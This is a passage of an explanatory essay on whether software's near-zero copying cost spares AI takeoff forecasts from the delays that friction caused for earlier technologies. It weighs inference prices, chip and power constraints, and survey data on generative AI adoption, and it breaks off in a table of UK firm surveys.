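# Does the low marginal cost of software exempt AI from forecast errors caused by real-world friction?

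## Why would cheap copying exempt AI from past forecast errors?

Forecasts of new technologies have often predicted economic effects years or decades too early, even when the technology worked more or less as promised. A common explanation is friction, which means anything that delays or shrinks the effects of a working technology, such as construction, installation, training, reorganization, liability, or regulation. A forecaster who ignores friction makes a friction-driven forecast error, predicting effects that are too early or too large. The usual correction is to estimate when the technology will work, then add time for everything else people must do before it has economic effects.

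Forecasters disagree about whether AI forecasts need that discount. Some expect an AI takeoff, a period in which AI capability, or the economy because of AI, grows far faster than before. Skeptics answer that hospitals, factories and courts change slowly no matter what AI can do. One reply to the skeptics is the exemption claim, which holds that AI forecasts need no discount for friction because AI is software and copies at almost no cost. Those who make this reply add that hundreds of millions of people already use AI, and conclude that the delays that held back electricity should not hold back AI.

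### A power station and a phone app

A company that has built one power station and wants a second has to find another site, get permits, order turbines, hire builders and connect the plant to the grid. The second station costs about as much as the first and takes about as long. A company that has written a phone app can supply every further copy as a download. Economists call the cost of producing one more unit, once the first exists, the marginal cost. It is very high for the power station and close to zero for the app.

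The developer deploys the app by putting it in an app store, which makes it available to users. A clinic adopts the app when it decides to book its appointments through it. Diffusion is the spread of use through a society, including how often, how deeply and for what purposes people use the technology. Cheap copying makes deployment nearly instant and removes price as a reason not to adopt the app. It does much less for diffusion, because the clinic still has to retrain its receptionists, move its records and decide who is responsible for a missed appointment.

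Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gave an example of the gap between deployment and diffusion in September 2025. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Diffusion had barely begun even though the models were fully deployed. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, then added an automatic switch that chooses the model for the user, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. That increase fits their argument less well, because it shows that a software update can remove some friction.

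### The argument, premise by premise

The case for an exemption is strongest when it includes the networks and devices already in place. Electricity needed wires, motors and new appliances. Even to use the internet, a household in the 1990s had to buy an expensive computer and wait years for faster lines and more websites. AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, and it takes instructions in ordinary language. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the exemption, but they acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology that the deployment of new AI capabilities, once gradual, is now instantaneous.

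Set out in steps, with the evidence that bears on each, the argument runs as follows.

1. Past forecasts ran early because physical things take years to build and distribute. The evidence here is historical: old forecasts, and the record of what actually held each technology up. Electrification is the classic example of a late payoff, as the economist Paul Krugman notes.
2. Software has no such delay, because a finished program copies for almost nothing and travels over networks that already exist. If that is right, forecasts about earlier software and internet services should have run early less often than forecasts about machines, and anyone can check whether they did.
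3. AI is software in the sense that matters, so one more hour of AI work costs almost nothing. This is a question about the price of inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, and which uses chips and electricity each time.
4. Record adoption confirms that AI meets little friction. Surveys and usage logs bear on this premise, provided that they measure hours and tasks as well as users.
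5. Forecasts of AI takeoff therefore need no discount. Figures for economic output, and measures of AI progress itself, can count against this conclusion.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if slow construction was the only cause of the earlier errors. Suppose a technology delivers its benefits thirty years later than forecast, with ten of those years spent on construction and twenty on redesigning work around it. Cheap copying would remove the ten years of construction, so a forecast for a software version should still be pushed back by twenty years. The exemption claim would not push it back at all. This objection does not affect the more modest claim that AI forecasts need a smaller correction than power station forecasts, which few people on either side would dispute.

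The best-known support for the premise about adoption is the report that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object in AI as Normal Technology that the hard parts of diffusion, such as changing how one works, cannot even start in that time. A count of early users shows that deployment was fast, which nobody doubts, but not that the later delays are gone.

### What a forecast is about

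The claim that cheap copying exempts AI from past forecast errors can be right for some forecasts but not others. Forecasts of how many people use AI, how much the economy produces, and how capable AI is are easy to confuse.

Cheap copying directly increases the number of users. A company can offer a new model to everyone with an internet connection on the day of release, so a forecast of user numbers needs little allowance for construction or delivery.

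Economic output rises when people and firms produce more in the same hours or produce things they couldn't before, and that usually requires them to work differently. A firm can give every employee an AI subscription in an afternoon and still produce what it produced last year.

AI capability depends on research, chips and experiments inside a small number of companies, so the slow habits of hospitals and courts may hardly affect it. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the blog Offsetting Behaviour, relays a version of this point from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argues that a technology's ability to improve itself does not speed up its adoption. This is the firm's opinion and not a finding, but the distinction between capability and adoption is sound.

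*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, draws similar distinctions. It separates when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. According to the report, computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its economic effects. A forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. AGI here means roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the report and the researchers checked it, so it is more useful as a summary of positions than as a source of facts.

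The word "takeoff" has the same ambiguity, and Sarma and colleagues contrast two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by capability, as the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense could happen inside a laboratory while economic statistics hardly change.

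Some forecasters have been more accurate about AI's capabilities than about its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, published predictions for the years up to 2026. *AI as Normal Technology* credits him with eerie accuracy on the technology but says his predictions about its social impact did not even point in the right direction overall. This is his opponents' judgment, though they report that he conceded the point. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. In a World Bank conference talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares that advice with projections that the profession will grow for decades. He adds that the growth does not seem to come from any identified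 skill at which radiologists still beat the software. If he is right, Hinton's error lay less in predicting the capability than in inferring its effect on jobs, a step that did not depend on manufacturing any machines.

The three targets influence one another. Narayanan argues that adoption also limits invention, because AI has used up what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. If so, real-world friction slows capability too. Kokotajlo and his colleagues reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. They argue that the cars took so long because current AI needs so much data, and that this need can shrink.

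### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the fullest case for keeping the discount. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades, so "normal" does not mean trivial.

Their argument divides the path from an idea to its economic effect into four stages. The table follows the slides of Narayanan's talk.

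| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Capable models are not yet reliable; the last steps to a working product are hard |
| Early adoption | Individuals who build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
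| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes in organizations, laws and norms |

Legal work shows how the stages are separate. A model that passes the bar exam is an invention. Lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, as Narayanan remarks, so the model is not yet a useful product. A company may then build a legal research tool on the model, which is product innovation. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, diffusion comes later, when someone persuades law firms to adopt the tool en masse. Adaptation would come after that, when firms change how they staff cases and courts decide what a lawyer may delegate.

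The last column does not include the cost of a copy. Cheap copying speeds up the step from product innovation to early adoption by making a slow rollout immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in AI as Normal Technology, but conclude that it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. Overcoming many of the remaining limits requires people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of the delay are obvious.

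They expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because they think a better model does not remove the obstacles outside it. They warn readers not to count a disappointing new model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. They are also skeptical of AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers, because a firm would still have to test the agents and fit them into its procedures.

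### The case that capable AI overcomes friction

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters. A hospital that buys a specialized prediction tool negotiates for months, pays for integration and trains its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type the plan into a chatbot. On this account, the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and much of the spread bypasses institutions. AI fits into existing work with almost no effort because it resembles a person, so a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal.

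This adds to the case for an exemption because it addresses reorganization, which cheap copying does not. The evidence for it is mixed, as medicine shows. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis, and many of the other uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. The two sides disagree about how much AI has changed doctors' work, which a count of users doesn't measure. Integration is also not always so easy, because it can require engineers' time, which can't be copied for free. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as John Deere, the farm machinery maker, to fit AI to their needs.

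The group concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, where firms may have to build robots and refit factories. Much of its confidence rests on AI companies using AI to improve AI, which they can do without permission from institutions such as hospitals. It expects this to happen some time within two to ten years of its 2025 reply, and to continue until the resulting systems can overcome most remaining obstacles themselves.

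Sarma and colleagues call this disagreement the "diffusion crux". They use "crux" to mean a question whose answer would change a person's forecast. Here the question is how quickly AGI would transform the economy and society once it existed. Those who expect rapid diffusion think that very capable systems would adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, and that competition between firms and between states would push everyone to adopt them. Those who expect slow diffusion think that regulators, liability, infrastructure and public opposition would delay adoption however capable the systems were.

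Evidence from current systems may not settle this question. Sarma and colleagues point out that fast uptake with small economic effects could mean either that integration is slow or that a large payoff is on its way. The essay *ai is not normal technology* argues that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI belongs in the same category as past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

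The exemption claim is therefore separate from the rapid-diffusion position. The rapid-diffusion position depends on AI systems that can remove the obstacles to their own adoption, which its supporters expect only in the future. Such systems would spread quickly even if each copy were expensive to run. Without that ability, AI could take years to spread even if copying were free, because organizations would still have to change. The exemption claim instead assumes that AI's marginal cost is already close to zero, which we can check against current prices.

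## What does one more unit of AI work cost?

A phone app uses the customer's phone and battery, so another hour of use costs its developer almost nothing. A large AI model runs on chips that the developer owns or rents, and every answer takes up time on some of them. Whether AI has the cost structure of an app therefore depends on whether one means the cost of copying the model, answering one more query, or serving a large new workload.

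Copying a model is as cheap as the case for exempting AI requires. A model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. But the copy can't do any work until someone loads it onto chips with enough memory to hold it, and no phone has that much.

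One more query takes chip time and electricity. If some chips are idle, the only extra cost is a very small amount of electricity. If all the chips are busy, another customer has to wait or go without.

For a large new workload, AI starts to resemble a power station more than an app, because adding the work requires new equipment. A bank that wants ten thousand AI agents working around the clock can't rely on chips that other customers briefly leave idle. Someone has to buy chips for the agents and, once existing data centers are full, build another with its own cooling and power supply.

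### How a bill adds up

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's price and adds up the results:

bill = (input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Input is what the model reads and output is what it writes. Cached tokens are text that the system recently processed and kept to make rereading it cheaper. Some models also have a charge for storing text in the cache.

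In late 2026 OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model. OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, lists the same prices on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Suppose a lawyer asks for a half-page summary of a ten-page contract. The contract is about 7,000 tokens and the summary 500, so the bill is 5.6 cents plus 2 cents. If the model first reasons for 5,000 tokens, the bill rises to about 28 cents, because developers generally charge for reasoning as output, as Google does for its Gemini models.

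The price also depends on how quickly the customer needs the work. OpenAI takes 40% off for background work that can wait up to eight hours, which brings a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra down to $24. Its "Ultrafast" service runs the same model for $120 per million output tokens, rising to $240 from March 2027. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. With faster service, fewer users generally share each reading, so each pays for more chip time.

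These are prices, not costs. They have to help pay for research, staff and the training of the next model, and they may include a large profit or be set below cost to gain market share. Price matters most to a firm deciding whether to use AI, but the number of chips matters more when forecasting how much work AI could do in total.

### Cheaper tokens, and many more of them

The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reports that its score on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. OpenAI also cut its price by 20% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and its mid-priced GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide from eesel, which sells customer-service software, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026,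 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. That is half the price of the earlier Claude Fable 5, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, rates Opus 5 as better at many tasks.

The price of the best available model doesn't fall as reliably. For prompts of ordinary length, Google charges $10 per million output tokens for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon, the successor to 3.1 Pro, started at $10, but Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a developer guide from October, lists it at $20 from December 1. Customers who always want the newest model may benefit little from falling prices.

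A task can use far more tokens than it used to. A model that reasons before it answers writes thousands of tokens that the user may never read. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It calls the model again at every step, and the model usually has to process the earlier steps again. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work for days and to coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. According to eesel, the bill for Opus 5 depends mainly on the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does on a request.

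Developers are also trying to reduce token use. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. But a falling price per token is a poor guide to what a firm will spend, because the bill per task can still grow. A larger bill can still be good value, since an agent that repairs a program does more than a chatbot that explains the error message.

### An hour of agent work

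In this example, an agent spends an hour on two half-hour programming tasks, using GPT-6.2 Astra at OpenAI's standard prices. The other assumptions are as follows.

- The agent calls the model 60 times per task, and each call takes 30 seconds.
- The model writes 1,500 tokens per call, or 50 per second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a similar speed, 52.8 tokens per second, for Opus 5.
- Each call brings in 2,000 tokens of new material, such as files or test results.
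- The model rereads everything from earlier in the task, from the cache. By the last call that is over 200,000 tokens.
- There are no separate charges for tools or long prompts.

| What the agent uses in an hour | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 180,000 | $40.00 | $7.20 |
| New text, stored in the cache | 417,000 | $10.00 | $4.17 |
| Old text, reread from the cache | 12.2 million | $0.40 | $4.89 |
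| Total | 12.8 million | | $16.26 |

The agent processes about 1,700 times as many tokens as the simple contract summary and costs about 200 times as much. Without the cache, the same hour would cost $108. At the prices of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, it would cost about $26. The cost fell from $26 to $16, much more than the 20% cut in the main prices, because OpenAI cut the price of cached text by 60%. For agents, the price of cached text can matter more than the main prices.

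If a worker costs an employer $50 an hour, including benefits, the agent costs about a third as much. The $50 is an assumption, and wages differ widely. At that wage, the agent pays for itself if an hour of its work saves the employee more than 20 minutes, after subtracting the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. If half of its attempts fail, each successful hour has to save more than 40 minutes. A good programming agent can easily save that much. Where a worker costs $10 an hour, the same agent would have to save more than an hour and a half per hour of work, even if none of its attempts failed.

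Heavy use costs much more. Romão's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* reports $200 to $400 an hour for agents running on Fable 5, as much as a dozen or two of the agents in the example. Romão works for CostLens, which tracks AI model use, and the range comes from early users' reports, so it is a rough indication at best. It is plausible, though, for a team of agents or for one agent that makes poor use of the cache. A thousand agents like the one in the example would cost $16,000 an hour.

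### How many agents can a million chips run?

If copying were the only cost, a developer could meet any demand for agents by starting more of them. In practice each one needs a share of a chip. Suppose that a company has one million AI chips and uses half of them to serve customers, keeping the rest for training and research. Suppose also that each chip can run two agents like the one above at the same time. Then

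1,000,000 chips × ½ × 2 agents per chip = 1,000,000 agents.

AI agents work 168 hours a week and full-time employees work 40, so a million agents supply as many hours as 4.2 million employees, although an hour of agent work may be worth more or less than an hour of human work.

The least certain number here is two agents per chip. It depends on the size of the model, the amount of text the model keeps in memory, and the design of the chip. If engineers could run 20 agents on each chip, the total would rise to ten million without any new construction. Software can improve much faster than the stock of chips can grow, which is the best reason to think that a fixed stock limits AI work less than it appears to.

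Electricity is a small part of what each agent costs, but supplying enough of it for many agents is hard. Assume that a chip serves two agents and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, and that power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each agent then uses 7.5 cents of electricity an hour, compared with a price of about $16. But the million chips together draw 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. A hundred million agents would need 50 million chips and 75 gigawatts, or 15% of average US electricity use if that is about 500 gigawatts. Even a company willing to pay ten times the going rate couldn't get that much power next year.

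### Building for the next workload

The construction shows up in the US national accounts. Business investment in computers and related equipment ran at an annual rate of $406 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*, a table of US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) figures. From 2000 through 2017, while software and internet services spread through most of the economy, that rate stayed between about $75 billion and $110 billion. The figures are in current dollars and date from July 2026.

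Some of these computers are not for AI, so Epoch AI, a research group, isolates AI's share by counting only computer spending above the earlier trend, then adding data center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses this method to estimate AI's share at about 0.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. The method could overstate AI's share if companies are also buying more computers for other purposes, or understate it if they are buying fewer.

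The build-out has continued since then. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from a first estimate of 3.4%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were revised up. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) links the stronger investment to AI and software. But much of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic work. Spending on the build-out measures what it costs to supply AI,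 not what people produce with it.

Prices suggest that the supply of hardware is struggling to keep up with demand. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Baker (2026) notes that computer prices, which usually fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate. He attributes the rise to demand for chips, and adds that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers. Surging demand for AI has made the next server more expensive, whereas a surge in downloads of an app doesn't make the next copy more expensive to supply.

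One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to feed data to the processor very quickly. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes it as an increasingly binding constraint as models grow. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. A new memory factory takes years to build, so extra orders raise prices well before they raise supply.

A lack of power can delay a data center even after the chips arrive. A large one needs a connection to the grid, and the utility may first have to build lines and substations or find new generating capacity, which can take years. If the building takes 18 months and the connection takes four years, the AI work has to wait for the connection. Some developers install generators on site to avoid the wait, but generators also require equipment, fuel and permits.

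Most of the construction may still lie ahead. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes a Brookings paper whose central case has the United States spending $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure, including power systems, from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. The scenario counts more kinds of spending than Epoch AI does, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI expands for free.

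Developers also limit how much customers can use their models. Google offers free access to smaller models through its service for programmers, but not to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, while those on the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits to use it. A chip shortage could explain such limits, but so could a company's desire to move customers to more expensive plans, so the limits are weaker evidence of scarcity than the rise in hardware prices.

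Prices per token fell in the same months that hardware became more expensive. Developers are either getting more work out of each chip or accepting thinner margins. They could keep improving chip efficiency for years, but they could not keep cutting their margins for that long.

### When the cost hardly matters

Defenders of the exemption claim can accept all of this and reply that the cost, though not zero, is negligible. An employer who pays someone $50 an hour spends 83 cents a minute, while the contract summary costs 28 cents even with reasoning. Nobody will refuse to use AI for such a task because of the price. Cheaper models strengthen the reply. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, the hour of agent work would cost about 26 cents, if Luna could do it. OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live costs 5 cents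 a minute while active, or $3 an hour.

The reply holds for most of what office workers ask of a chatbot, such as drafting, summarizing, translating, looking things up, and fixing short programs. It also holds for longer work when mistakes are easy to spot and the worker's time is expensive. In these cases, a forecaster has almost no reason to expect a delay because of the cost of inference, and any delay must have another cause, such as training or reorganization.

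The reply fails when each piece of work is worth very little. At 500 tokens a page, a company would pay about $4 million to have a strong model read a billion-page archive, for the reading alone, and most of the pages would contain nothing useful. The reply is also weaker when a task needs hundreds of agents, or when only the most expensive model is good enough.

A low price for one customer doesn't guarantee enough supply for everyone at once. An economic takeoff, in which AI soon does as much work as the whole labor force, would require hundreds of millions of agents or much more efficient ones. A takeoff in capability would require fewer customers but not necessarily fewer chips, because AI companies train models and run experiments on the same kinds of machines that serve the public. Unless efficiency grows fast enough to make up for any shortage, forecasts of either takeoff have to include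 the time it takes to build factories, data centers and power lines.

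## Is generative AI being adopted faster than earlier technologies?

Shortages of chips and power may limit how much work AI can do, but they haven't kept people from trying it. Supporters of the exemption claim believe AI has been adopted at record speed. To check this, a researcher has to count users of AI and of an older technology in the same way, and decide when each technology began.

### A question from 1984

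The most careful comparison reuses an old questionnaire. In October 1984, interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. Forty years later, for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then asked about use outside work. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, such as ChatGPT. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that he and his coauthors also kept the original order of the questions so they could compare the technologies directly.

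More than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answered the economists' survey online in August and November 2024. People who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology, so the economists compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. The economists found 29% six to nine months later, so the online panel probably didn't inflate their result much.

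The comparison measures each technology's adoption from the appearance of its first mass-market product. It uses August 1981 for the personal computer (PC), when IBM released its PC; April 1995 for the internet, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic; and November 2022 for generative AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Share of US adults under 65 | Generative AI after 2 years | PC after 3 years | Internet after 2 years |
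|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Use at work (workers only) | 27% | 25% | no separate figure |
| Use outside work | 34% | 5% | no separate figure |

Overall, AI spread faster than either of the other two technologies, but its lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work. Workplace adoption of AI after two years was about the same as that of the PC after three.

The economists have since raised their estimates. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, puts overall use in late 2024 at 45%. It describes adoption at work as faster than the PC's, while the working paper had described it as only equally fast. The economists' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, now puts use at work at 33% and 31% for the two quarters in which they ran the surveys. AI's lead over the PC at work therefore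 comes largely from a revision of five or six percentage points.

The size of AI's lead also depends on the start dates. Counting the PC from 1977, when Apple and two other companies were already selling popular small computers, would make its adoption look slower and AI's lead larger. Counting AI from an earlier date would shrink the lead. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* considers starting with GPT-3, which OpenAI released about two years before ChatGPT. The 2024 surveys would then measure AI adoption after four years. Internet adoption rose from 20% in its second year to 60% in its seventh, so if it grew in a straight line, it would have been about 36% in its fourth, not far below AI's 40% or 45%. ChatGPT is the fairer starting point for a mass-market product, since GPT-3 was mainly a tool for programmers, but the exact size of the lead deserves little weight.

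### After the first two years

Generative AI use has continued to grow, from 44.6% of adults under 65 in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Over the same period, the share of workers using it at work rose from 33% to 45%.

That is an increase of about ten percentage points a year in overall use, compared with about eight a year for the internet between its second and seventh years. AI is still roughly 30 points ahead of where the internet was at the same age, but it already had about 25 points of that lead by late 2024. AI therefore outpaced the internet mainly in its first two years.

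Other surveys broadly agree on overall use but disagree about use at work. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that tracks several surveys, also reports 62% overall use for May 2026. For use at work, it reports that the polling firm Gallup and Bick and colleagues find increases toward 50%, while Hartley and colleagues find a decrease. Gallup's figure reached 50% in February 2026 in a poll of 23,717 employees, but only 13% used AI every day, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, reports that three in four adults have used generative AI and nearly half use it weekly. The higher overall figure counts anyone who has ever tried it.

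In some industries, almost everyone likely to adopt generative AI may already have done so. Bick and colleagues find that 65% of workers in the information industry, which includes publishing and software, used generative AI for work in the third quarter of 2024, and 68% did in the first quarter of 2026. In between, the figure ranged from 57% to 70%, probably because the survey reaches few of these workers each quarter. If adoption in this industry has leveled off, further growth in the national rate has to come from industries that have been slower to adopt it.

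Early adopters of AI also resemble early adopters of the PC. In 2024, workers with a university degree were about twice as likely to use AI on the job as those without one, and the same was true of computers in 1984. If price had been the main obstacle for less educated workers, a free product might have narrowed that gap. It didn't narrow, which suggests that the kind of work people do matters more than the price of the tool.

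### A century of household technologies

Epoch AI's own comparison goes back much further, to electricity and the telephone. It uses a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig that shows the share of US households that had various technologies over time. For each technology, Epoch AI measured how many years it took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households. It then fitted a line through the results for each threshold to see whether newer technologies reached it sooner.

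Newer technologies reached the higher adoption thresholds faster. The fitted time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to about 17 years for one introduced in 2000. If the fitted trends held for ChatGPT, introduced in 2022, it would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households, 10.5 years to reach 30% and 12 years to reach 50%.

ChatGPT spread much faster. Epoch AI estimates that it took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans, and about six months more to reach 30%. OpenAI doesn't publish a count of American users, so Epoch AI multiplied the worldwide number by the US share of visits to the ChatGPT website. This method is rough, but even a 50% error would not explain the difference between two years and eight. Bick and colleagues' series, which covers all generative AI and counts any use, passed 50% in the second quarter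 of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT was released.

The comparison measures AI use by individuals but adoption of earlier technologies by households, as Epoch AI acknowledges. This difference alone makes AI adoption look slower than it was. If 10% of adults use a chatbot and every household has two adults who decide independently, 19% of households contain a user. But what counts as adoption also differs, and this makes AI adoption look faster. A family that counted as having electricity had paid to wire the house, while a person who counts as a weekly ChatGPT user may have typed only one question.

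Epoch AI included only technologies that reached all four adoption thresholds, which excluded the internet because the data ended in 2005, before it had reached 70%. Yet 20% of adults were using the internet within two years of its commercial start in 1995, the date from which Bick and colleagues count. It would have beaten the 8-year forecast for reaching 10% as easily as ChatGPT did, although it had an advantage because many people were already online before 1995. Epoch AI also found that the time to reach 10% had not shortened for newer technologies, and the trend line sloped slightly upward. The 8-year figure is therefore closer to a historical average than to the end of an accelerating trend, and most of the technologies behind it are machines that households had to buy.

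### One hundred million users in two months

A widely shared chart compares the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users with the years that Instagram, Spotify and Netflix needed. Epoch AI reproduces it as evidence that AI has spread unusually fast, even by the standards of recent consumer apps.

Narayanan and Kapoor object in AI as Normal Technology that the other services faced obstacles that ChatGPT didn't. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends joined, so they started slowly. Spotify was invitation-only at first. Netflix launched with a limited catalog and required a subscription. ChatGPT was free, open to anyone and useful to its first user. The chart also leaves out apps that grew as fast or faster, such as the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads. Threads could recruit from Instagram's existing users, and Narayanan and Kapoor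 consider it something of a dud despite its fast start.

They add that the chart stops before growth slowed. A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. They infer from this that the first users were curious people responding to publicity.

The objection to the chart is sound, but later growth weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's account of who the first users were. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, ChatGPT had about 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025. These figures aren't fully consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's, perhaps because some count monthly users and others weekly users. Either way, growth slowed in 2023 and then sped up again, which doesn't usually happen to an app that people try only because others are talking about it.

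Their more basic point, that deployment is not diffusion, applies to the surveys as well as to the chart. A person who answers "yes" may use AI all day or once a month. About a quarter of users report daily use, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of research by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. More than 40% of job tasks have at least a fifth of the people who perform them using AI for the task, but less than 3% have at least half. Two people with the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all, so access to the technology does not explain the difference.

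### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend so much on the survey that they can support almost any view of how fast adoption is happening. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It also notes that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

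In the UK alone, surveys conducted within about eight months of one another produced very different estimates of AI adoption. The government's own survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports its main result. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a separate survey of business conditions. The British Chambers of Commerce surveyed mostly small and mid-sized firms, as reported in *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (IT Brief UK, 2026).

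| UK survey | Date | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive survey (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 to January 2026 | Broad panel; senior executives answer | 71% |
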